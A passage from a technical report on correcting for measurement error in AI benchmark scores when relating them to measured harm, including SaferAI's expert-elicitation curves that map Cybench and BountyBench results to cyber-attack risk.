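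The draws also have to use the measured harm. Among models that score 70, the expected chance of a successful attack is 52.8%. If a particular model's measured rate is 67.8%, its true capability is more likely to be on the high side, and the centre of its draws moves from 66 to 67. Using the outcome to estimate the predictor restores the right relationship between them, though it may seem circular. This method, called multiple imputation, is one of the four that Thiébaut and colleagues compare.

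| What the analyst redraws | Average slope |
|---|---|
| Scores, from their error bars | 0.53 |
| True capabilities, given the scores | 0.64 |
| True capabilities, given the scores and the measured harm | 0.80 |

### A capability index redrawn 100 times

Redrawing scores is still a useful test of whether a conclusion would hold if the scores were noisier. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which studied how well language models can convey 1,270 concepts to one another in words, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each concept, they plotted 14 models' performance against a capability index. They classified 884 of the curves as still rising, 321 as levelling off at or above a reference standard, and 65 as levelling off below it.

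The index came from 240 simple judgements that a computer program can check. The researchers estimated its error by comparing results from two halves of this test. The standard error was 0.07 for most models and 0.24 for Llama-3.3-70B, while the index ranged over more than two units. The researchers then used these standard errors to redraw every model's index 100 times and reclassified the curves.

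The most common classification across redraws matched the original for 97% of the concepts, and the same three of five comparisons between kinds of concept remained significant. But the number of concepts that levelled off below the standard varied from 46 to 100. A concept in that group kept its classification in 82% of redraws on average.

The mixture of stable and unstable results is expected given the spread of the models' scores. If most of the standard errors are 0.07, λ is about 0.98 across all 14 models, so adding more noise should change little. Among the four strongest models, λ is only about 0.6, because their scores are close together and one of them is Llama-3.3-70B. Whether a curve levels off below the standard depends largely on the spacing of those four models.

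The scale of the index mattered more than its random error. Spangher and colleagues built a different index from the same test. It ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97), but using it changed 30% of the classifications and shrank the group of 65 to 12. Replacing the scores with equally spaced ranks instead increased that group to 273. An analyst who redraws scores on only one scale would miss this source of uncertainty.

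### Using one half of the items to correct the other

Splitting a test in half can also correct a slope without a separate estimate of λ. The analyst divides the items at random into halves A and B and scores every model on both. The corrected slope is

cov(W_B, Y) / cov(W_B, W_A).

Economists call W_B an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must be related to true capability but unrelated to the error in W_A and to ε. In the running example, each half has a noise variance of 50, so an ordinary regression on one half gives a slope of 80 / 150 = 0.53. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the covariance between the two scores contains only true differences between models, and the corrected slope is 80 / 100 = 0.8.

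Using half A to correct half B gives a second estimate, and averaging the two uses all the data. The average exactly equals the full-test slope divided by a λ estimated from the same two halves. The split-half method therefore needs no outside information about noise, but it provides no more information than this simpler correction.

The split-half correction adjusts the slope too little if the halves share an error. Suppose how well the prompt happens to suit each model accounts for 15 of the 25 units of noise variance, and the evaluators used the same prompt for both halves. The covariance between the halves is then 115 instead of 100, and the corrected slope is only 0.70. Using a different prompt, harness and judge for each half would bring the slope closer to 0.8.

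The test that Spangher and colleagues used contains a real example of an error that both halves of a test can share. Gemma-2-27B scored 1.10 on their index, far below the smaller Gemma-2-9B at 2.04, although an outside leaderboard consistently ranked the larger model higher. The larger model had performed at chance on questions with several clauses. Its results were stable across the two halves, so splitting the test did not reveal the problem.

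*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) applies a similar method to political texts. Researchers often measure a quality of each text with a language model or other software, then use that measure as a predictor. Canen and Enamorado split the texts, rather than test items, into two groups. They match each text in one group with the most similar text in the other and use that match's measurement as the instrument.

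They tested the method on simulated documents with a true slope of −2. At a medium noise level, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the ordinary slope was 0.68 with either 5,000 or 50,000 documents, while the corrected slope's error fell from 0.35 to 0.16 with the larger sample. With low noise and 5,000 documents, however, the ordinary slope was more accurate, with an error of 0.18 against 0.25. When all the documents shared the same measurement error, the correction reduced the error at medium noise only from 1.01 to 0.92.

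Canen and Enamorado then reanalysed a study of more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments, which had found that speeches on topics associated with women drew weaker reactions, especially when men gave them. They write in their introduction that the effect grew by 50% to 100% for most outcomes. Their detailed results support that range mainly for the interaction, which measures how much the effect differs when the speaker is a woman. Seven of the eleven main effects grew by 33% to 61%, including a 38% increase for applause. The effect on whether a speech drew any reaction hardly changed.

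We would expect these increases if the predictor is noisy, but some could have other causes. The correction used only part of the original data, and it assumes that nothing else in a text affects the reactions. For example, a similar speech might come from the same heated debate, and would then help to predict interruptions for reasons unrelated to gender. This would make the corrected slope wrong, possibly too steep.

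The second reanalysis is less conclusive. It covers Chinese firms' spending on poverty relief after the government launched a campaign in 2015. A one-point rise in a firm's political risk was associated with 1.6% more spending in the original study and 2.1% more after correction. The standard error more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate's confidence interval easily includes the original estimate.

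An AI analyst should split the items rather than the models, so that every model stays in the regression and the instrument measures the same model rather than a similar one. The disadvantage is that a model's error in half B may be related to ε, for example if the human trial used the same faulty harness. Canen and Enamorado's method allows for such a link within a text because its instrument comes from another text.

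### A Bayesian model of true capability

A Bayesian model treats every model's true capability as unknown and estimates it together with the slope. Thiébaut and colleagues describe three components: a model of the outcome, a model of the true predictor, and a model of its measurement. For a test on which an AI model solves k of n items, a simple version is

Y ~ Normal(α + βX, σ²)

X ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

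k ~ Binomial(n, X/100).

The symbol ~ means "follows this distribution". In practice, analysts usually put the bell curve on the log-odds of X, which keeps X between 0 and 100. They choose a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes what values are plausible before the analysts see the data. An algorithm then generates thousands of sets of plausible values for all the unknowns. Each set includes true capabilities that fit both the scores and the measured harm, so the slope isn't flattened as it is when analysts redraw scores from their error bars.

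The binomial line calculates the noise from the number of items. It gives a model with a 40-item score less influence than one with a 400-item score, and it also works for a model that solved nothing. But it assumes that all n attempts are independent. If evaluators run 40 items ten times each, treating the results as 400 independent attempts gives a standard error of 2.5 points. In Miller's example, where chances of success are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the real standard error is 5 points.

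This mistake would leave most of the flattening in place. With noise of 2.5 points, the model would use a λ of about 0.95 instead of 0.8 and correct the slope from 0.64 to only 0.67. Modelling each item's ten results with a beta-binomial distribution avoids the problem because it lets the chance of success vary between items. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is four times the binomial figure, so the 400 attempts count as 100 independent ones.

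If all the AI models took the same items, fitting a separate binomial for each model can make the corrected slope too steep, because it treats the chance error from the draw of items as independent between models. Giving each item its own difficulty, as a Rasch model does, separates this shared error from the rest.

### Estimating the true scores along with the curve

Deming regression also treats true scores as unknowns, but needs no prior. Ting sets out the method for a straight line. It chooses the slope and the true scores together, so that they stay close to both the observed scores and the observed outcomes. How much it relies on each depends on r, the variance of the errors in the outcome divided by the variance of the errors in the scores. The slope is

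(S_yy − r S_xx + √((S_yy − r S_xx)² + 4r S_xy²)) / (2 S_xy),

where S_xx and S_yy are the variances of the scores and outcomes and S_xy is their covariance. (Ting uses sums instead of averages, which gives the same slope.)

In the running example, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for ε, the variance of the scores is 125, the variance of measured harm is 289, and their covariance is 80. The ratio r is 225/25 = 9, and the formula gives a slope of 0.8. But the numerator of r has to include everything besides capability that affects measured harm. Suppose the human trials have a standard error of 10 points and differences in safeguards account for the rest of the variance in ε. An analyst who enters only the trials' error would set r to 100/25 = 4 and get a slope of 1.08, which is 35% too steep.

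Ting extends the method to neural networks in a program called LatentNN. Ordinary training adjusts only the network's weights, but LatentNN also adjusts an estimate of each true input, starting from the observed value. It penalises both prediction errors and differences between the estimated and observed inputs. Each penalty is weaker when the analyst assumes larger errors of that kind.

With one input and noise as large as the true spread, LatentNN's predictions covered almost all of the range they should have, while an ordinary network's covered half. LatentNN did less well with three related inputs, raising that fraction from about 0.2 to 0.7. On simulated stellar spectra with 10% noise, the fraction was at least 0.95 with ten or thirty measurements per star, but only about 0.5 with three.

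All of these tests used simulated data with known error sizes. The method corrects too little if the assumed input noise is too low, and can overcorrect if it is too high. Ting recommends it when the true spread is at least twice the noise (a λ of at least 0.8) and the dataset has roughly 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A dataset of human uplift trials would be far too small.

### Ten models and an uncertain λ

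Correction removes bias but makes the slope more variable, so in a small sample it can increase the total error. The table shows the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true 0.8 in the running example, assuming trials have a standard error of 15 points and the analyst knows λ exactly.

| Number of models | Typical error, uncorrected slope | Typical error, corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
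| 10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

With fewer than about 45 models, the uncorrected slope is usually closer to the true slope than the corrected one, but it is still biased. Combining many small studies averages out their random errors but not this bias, so an analyst who plans to combine them should correct either each study's slope or the combined slope.

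With ten models, λ is hard to estimate. Even if the analyst knows the noise variance exactly, the observed variance of ten scores could easily be from 38 to 264. The estimated λ would then range from 0.33 to 0.91, and the correction would multiply the slope by between 1.1 and 3. The split-half method is even less stable. The true correlation between the halves is 0.67, but in a sample of ten models it could easily be 0.06, and the correction would then multiply the slope by more than eight.

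A Bayesian prior prevents such extreme results, but it also partly determines the answer. Suppose the corrected slope from ten models is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.57, and the prior for β has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate becomes about 0.63, and more than half of the information in it comes from the prior. Reporting results under several priors would show readers how much the data contributed.

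When λ comes from another set of models or from judgement, the analyst can report the corrected slope for a range of λ values. Nab and Groenwold propose this kind of sensitivity analysis for studies without repeat measurements. A fitted slope of 0.64 corrects to 0.71 if λ is 0.9, to 0.91 if 0.7, and to 1.07 if 0.6. With 1,000 models, the corrected interval is 0.69 to 0.91 if λ is exactly 0.8. It widens to 0.61 to 1.04 if λ could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. Adding more models to the regression would hardly narrow that range unless they also improved the estimate of λ.

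Errors that affect both the score and the measured harm are another reason to leave a slope uncorrected. In the earlier example of a shared lenient judge, the true slope is 0.8 and the uncorrected slope is 0.94. Dividing by λ raises the estimate to 1.18, which is further from the true value.

The uncorrected slope is also the right one for forecasting harm from a new model's score, if the model comes from the same population and takes the same test. Correcting the slope makes these forecasts less accurate, as LatentNN illustrates. When the noise was as large as the true spread, LatentNN's predictions covered the full range, but it made them from noisy inputs. With that much noise, a corrected straight line has twice the average squared error of the flattened line when both predict from noisy inputs.

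## Expert elicitation: reading a harm curve at a noisy score

An elicited curve needs none of the slope corrections described so far, because no test scores go into it. Noise enters later, when the analyst uses a model's score to place the model on the curve, and this noise needs a different remedy.

### How SaferAI builds a curve

The most developed example comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, whose researchers first tried the method in a two-hour online workshop. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists about the step in a criminal group's attack on a large company where the group has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success at 25% without help from a language model.

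The specialists looked at five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve. They discussed their first estimates in two separate groups and then revised them. The table averages the final estimates of the five specialists who rated every task, three in group A and two in group B.

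| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human time | All five | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% |

Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development is much messier than a competition puzzle. The small dip at Unbreakable is partly due to a specialist who considered the task more tedious than creative, which would make the human solution time a poor guide to its difficulty.

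The two December 2025 papers extended the method to whole attacks. For benchmarks without human solution times, Murray and colleagues have a language model rank the tasks by difficulty in several ways, then combine the rankings. They define the hardest task a model can solve as one it solves more than nine times out of ten, while also solving the easier tasks and usually failing on anything harder. Specialists give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two.

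The scenario of ransomware against a small company has ten factors to estimate at five levels of capability, so each specialist had to make 50 estimates, twice. Because this takes so much work, Murray and colleagues used nine human specialists for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with descriptions of five imaginary specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total losses than the model's did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

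### Which uncertainty the simulation carries

The researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. On each pass, the program picks one specialist, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that specialist's answers, and multiplies the values to get annual losses. The spread of the results shows how unsure the specialists are and how much they disagree. Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness represents uncertainty about the parameters, not variation from run to run.

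The specialists' ranges are an imperfect measure of that uncertainty. People whose best guesses are far from the group's average should report wider ranges. In the ransomware study, the correlation between a specialist's distance from the group's average and the width of their range averaged 0.38 across specialists, and was only 0.08 for one of them.

The published results do not account for error in the benchmark score. The software can accept a distribution over levels of capability, but Murray and colleagues gave a single level a probability of 100% in each of two cases: the best AI available when they ran the study, and a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest task in each benchmark. Only the first case contains measurement error, because the researchers stipulated the capability in the second. Their finding that current AI raises expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios therefore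 depends on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that the evaluations are accurate.

Other researchers have since taken up the method. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies it to cyber attacks and biological weapons to propose risk limits that would be comparable between companies. It calibrates the cyber model using public incident data and results from tests on simulated networks, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set a numerical limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, presents SaferAI's framework as one of two current approaches. Score error matters more once a limit depends on the result, because a lucky or unlucky test can move a model across the limit.

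### Which score to enter in which curve

Write h(X) for the elicited curve. When an analyst has a score w and wants the expected harm, the right estimate is

E[h(X) | W = w],

the average height of the curve over all the true capabilities that could have produced that score, weighted by how plausible each one is. If the curve is a straight line, this equals its height at the model's expected true capability, which is the calibrated score from regression calibration.

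A fitted curve has to be read at the raw score, so calibrating the score first is not always correct. In the running example, a model that scores 80 has an expected true capability of 74, and the correct forecast is a 59.2% chance of a successful attack. Suppose the specialists have judged the true line perfectly.

| | Raw score of 80 | Calibrated score of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to observed scores | **59.2%** | 55.4% |
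| Elicited line | 64.0% | **59.2%** |

Noise in the scores has already flattened the fitted line, so entering a calibrated score corrects for the same noise twice. The line elicited from experts doesn't include this correction, so the analyst has to make it.

The wording of the question determines whether to enter the raw score or one corrected for measurement error. SaferAI's specialists assume that a model really can solve a task, so the corrected score is the right input. If the researchers had instead asked them to assume that a developer had reported a score of 80, a careful specialist would have allowed for some luck in the report, and the raw score would be the right input. A questionnaire that mixes the two wordings would produce a curve that is wrong for either score.

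### Averaging over the plausible capabilities

A single calibrated score is not enough when the curve bends, and the pilot study's estimates can show how far short it falls. The five tasks rank 7th, 17th, 31st, 36th and 37th out of 42 in the Cybench difficulty ranking that Murray and colleagues print. If a model solves tasks strictly in order of difficulty, these positions correspond to capabilities of 17%, 40%, 74%, 86% and 88%. For this illustration, the curve starts at 25%, the baseline for a model that solves nothing, then joins the five averages with straight lines and stays flat above the last one.

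Suppose one model solves 5 of 40 tasks and another solves 35. If the tasks are a random sample, the 95% interval for the first model's true capability is about 5.5% to 26%, using Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the usual one for small tests. The last column averages the curve over the plausible capabilities, treating every true capability as equally likely before the test.

| Tasks solved | Interval for true capability | Curve at the observed score | Curve across the interval | Average over plausible capabilities |
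|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 5.5% to 26% | 26.5% | 25.7% to 30.6% | 27.0% |
| 35 of 40 | 74% to 94.5% | 55.7% | 35.5% to 58.2% | 50.5% |

The two scores are equally noisy, but the noise hardly matters for the weaker model because the curve is almost flat there. For the stronger model, reading the curve at the raw score overstates the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The curve falls steeply just below that model's score and can rise only a little above it, so the chance of success would drop more if the true score were lower than it would rise if the true score were higher by the same amount. Part of this asymmetry is artificial because the specialists did not consider a model that could solve anything harder than Frog WAF. If the true curve keeps rising beyond that point, the average chance of success would be higher than 50.5%.

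How much the noise matters also depends on which group's curve the analyst accepts. Across the stronger model's interval, group A's curve rises from 39% to 72%, while group B's rises only from 30% to 38%. At the hardest task, the two groups are 34 points apart. More testing would narrow the interval for capability but would not reduce the disagreement between the groups.

The interval is for generalized accuracy, so it is wider than one that covers only run noise. The wider interval is the better choice because Murray and colleagues encourage specialists to infer what broader abilities a model must have if it can solve everything up to a given task. A model that happens to do well on these 40 tasks could therefore mislead them. If the specialists were thinking only about these tasks, the interval should cover run noise alone.

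### From solved tasks to a level of capability

Models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the analyst needs a rule for turning a list of solved tasks into a single level. Murray and colleagues describe one for BountyBench, their benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. The best system they knew of, OpenAI's Codex with o3, had solved five tasks, or 12.5%. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their difficulty ranking of 47 tasks.

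Their rule adds up these positions, which gives 113. It then finds the largest number of tasks, counting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113, the rule treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Counting the solved tasks would have put it at number 5, and taking the hardest solved task would have put it at number 41.

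The rule gives hard tasks the most weight, so chance on a single hard task can change the result. If Codex had failed task 41, the sum would have been 72 and the level 11. The analyst would then have had to use the nearest lower task that the estimators had assessed, which is task 3. That one failure would have moved the reading from task 14 to task 3, because the network treats the assessed tasks as steps and doesn't interpolate between them.

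They also appear to make a mistake in applying the rule to the human specialists' curve. They choose a task in the program LibreChat, which they say is number 13, just below the limit of 14, but it is number 16 in their own list of assessed tasks. If 16 is correct, the rule should have selected task 3, and the human estimates for current AI are one level too high.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as solving a task. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues found that some specialists took "can solve" to mean succeeding once, while others took it to mean succeeding consistently. The later definition, succeeding more than nine times in ten, removes this ambiguity from the question, but the test results have to use the same definition. The cyber report describes the level in its network as the hardest task an agent can complete in a single try, but the BountyBench results it uses count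 a task as solved if any of three tries succeeded. The table shows how often a task would count as solved under each definition.

| True success rate on the task | One try | Any of three tries | At least nine of ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 49% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | 91% |

Murray and colleagues say that using three tries slightly overestimates the system's capabilities. But the overestimate is large for tasks that the system solves half the time or less, because the specialists assumed near-certain success. Murray and colleagues also expect that their figure for current AI is too low, because the public BountyBench leaderboard had no results for newer models.

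Even with the right definition, scores are noisy if evaluators make only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 80% falls short of the definition, but it would still get at least nine successes 38% of the time. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 90 successes, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

The riskiest rule is to score a model by the hardest task it ever solved. Suppose a benchmark has five very hard tasks, and a model solves each of them 20% of the time. The probability that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% with one try at each task, and 96% with three. The specialists' definition would place this model below all five tasks. This error always overstates the model's ability, and extra attempts make it worse unless the evaluators use them to estimate a success rate.

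For Cybench, Murray and colleagues tried three ways of converting the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. One used the overall score, one used only the easy tasks, and one also counted half of the medium tasks. Murray and colleagues describe the results as almost perfectly consistent. All three lead to the same task on the human specialists' curve, but that curve has only five steps. All three also use the same test results, so their agreement is no evidence that another test would give the same answer. The 95% interval for 20 out of 37 is 38% to 69%, which covers numbers 16 to 29 on the ranking of 42 tasks and four possible tasks on the ten-step curve.

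### One score behind several steps

In an attack with several steps, an error in the score affects every step at once. Take four steps that each have a 50% chance of success, according to curves read at the observed score. The true capability is uncertain, and this uncertainty moves all four probabilities up or down together by an amount e, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected chance of completing the attack is then

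E[(0.5 + e)⁴] = 0.5⁴ + 6 × 0.5² × E[e²] + E[e⁴] = 0.0625 + 0.0150 + 0.0003 = 0.078.

The terms in e and e³ average to zero because the errors are symmetric (the last figure assumes a bell curve). Multiplying the four point estimates gives 0.0625, so ignoring the shared error understates the average by a fifth. If the four errors were independent, the average would stay at 0.0625 because their products would average zero. The shared error also more than doubles the standard deviation of the joint probability, which is roughly 0.06, compared with 0.026 for independent errors.

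The effect grows with the number of factors that depend on the score. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, expected losses are the product of nine factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, six elicited step probabilities and the damage per attack. If one benchmark governed all nine and its error moved each up or down by 10%, expected losses would be about 40% higher than the product of the nine point estimates. The scenario uses two benchmarks, so the factors share only some of the error.

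Murray and colleagues point out that conditioning every step on a benchmark helps to capture the dependence between steps. This works for differences between known levels of capability, but if the analyst fixes the level at one value, the steps no longer share any uncertainty about capability. To include that uncertainty, the program has to draw one level of capability per pass and use it for every step that depends on that benchmark. Drawing a new level for each step would treat the errors as independent and lose the extra 0.015.

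To handle disagreement between specialists, the simulation already draws all the factors in a pass from the same person, so that someone who expects AI to help attackers a great deal can raise every factor together. With two benchmarks, the analyst should also draw the two levels jointly. If a model's Cybench score understates its ability, its BountyBench score probably does too, especially if the same weak harness held the model back on both.

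### Using the test results in place of a point value

All these conversion rules reduce the results to one level, which discards information that a Bayesian update keeps. In a Bayesian update, the analyst starts with a prior probability for each level, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability that a model at that level would produce the observed results), and rescales the products to add up to 1.

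In this example, the five tasks from the pilot study define six levels, from 0 to 5. A model at level 3 can solve the first three tasks, and a model at level 0 can solve none. To match the specialists' definition, we assume that a model solves each task within its level 95% of the time and each harder task 20% of the time. An evaluator runs every task once, and the model solves tasks 1, 2 and 5 but fails tasks 3 and 4.

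For level 2, the likelihood is 0.95² × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.116, because a model at that level would have to pass task 5 by luck. For level 5, it is 0.95³ × 0.05² = 0.002, because the model would have to fail two tasks that it nearly always solves. The next table starts from equal prior probabilities.

| Level | Likelihood | Updated probability | Specialists' estimate of attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
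| 0 | 0.005 | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.024 | 15.7% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 0.116 | 74.6% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 0.007 | 4.7% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 0.002 | 1.4% | 58.2% |

Weighting the last column by the updated probabilities gives 34.5%. The rule of taking the hardest task solved would have given 58.2%.

In this case, the estimate depends only slightly on the analyst's assumptions. Starting with a 50% prior probability on level 5, perhaps because the model is a new flagship, raises the estimate only to 35.8%. Assuming a 5% success rate on harder tasks instead of 20% gives 36.6%. A second run in which the model solved only tasks 1 and 2 would put the probability of level 2 at 95% and the estimate at 35.6%.

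Repeated runs can also show that none of the levels fits. Suppose the model solved Frog WAF in nine runs out of ten but kept failing the two tasks ranked just below it. Neither luck nor a single level of capability could explain that pattern, and the model would have a particular strength in attacking web applications. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that different models may pass the tasks in different orders. The specialists never estimated what an attacker could do with a model like this one, so the analyst would have to ask them.

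If the levels fit, the updated probabilities can replace the 100% on a single task in SaferAI's network. Each pass of the simulation would then draw a level from these probabilities, pick a specialist, and draw every factor from that specialist's estimates for that level.
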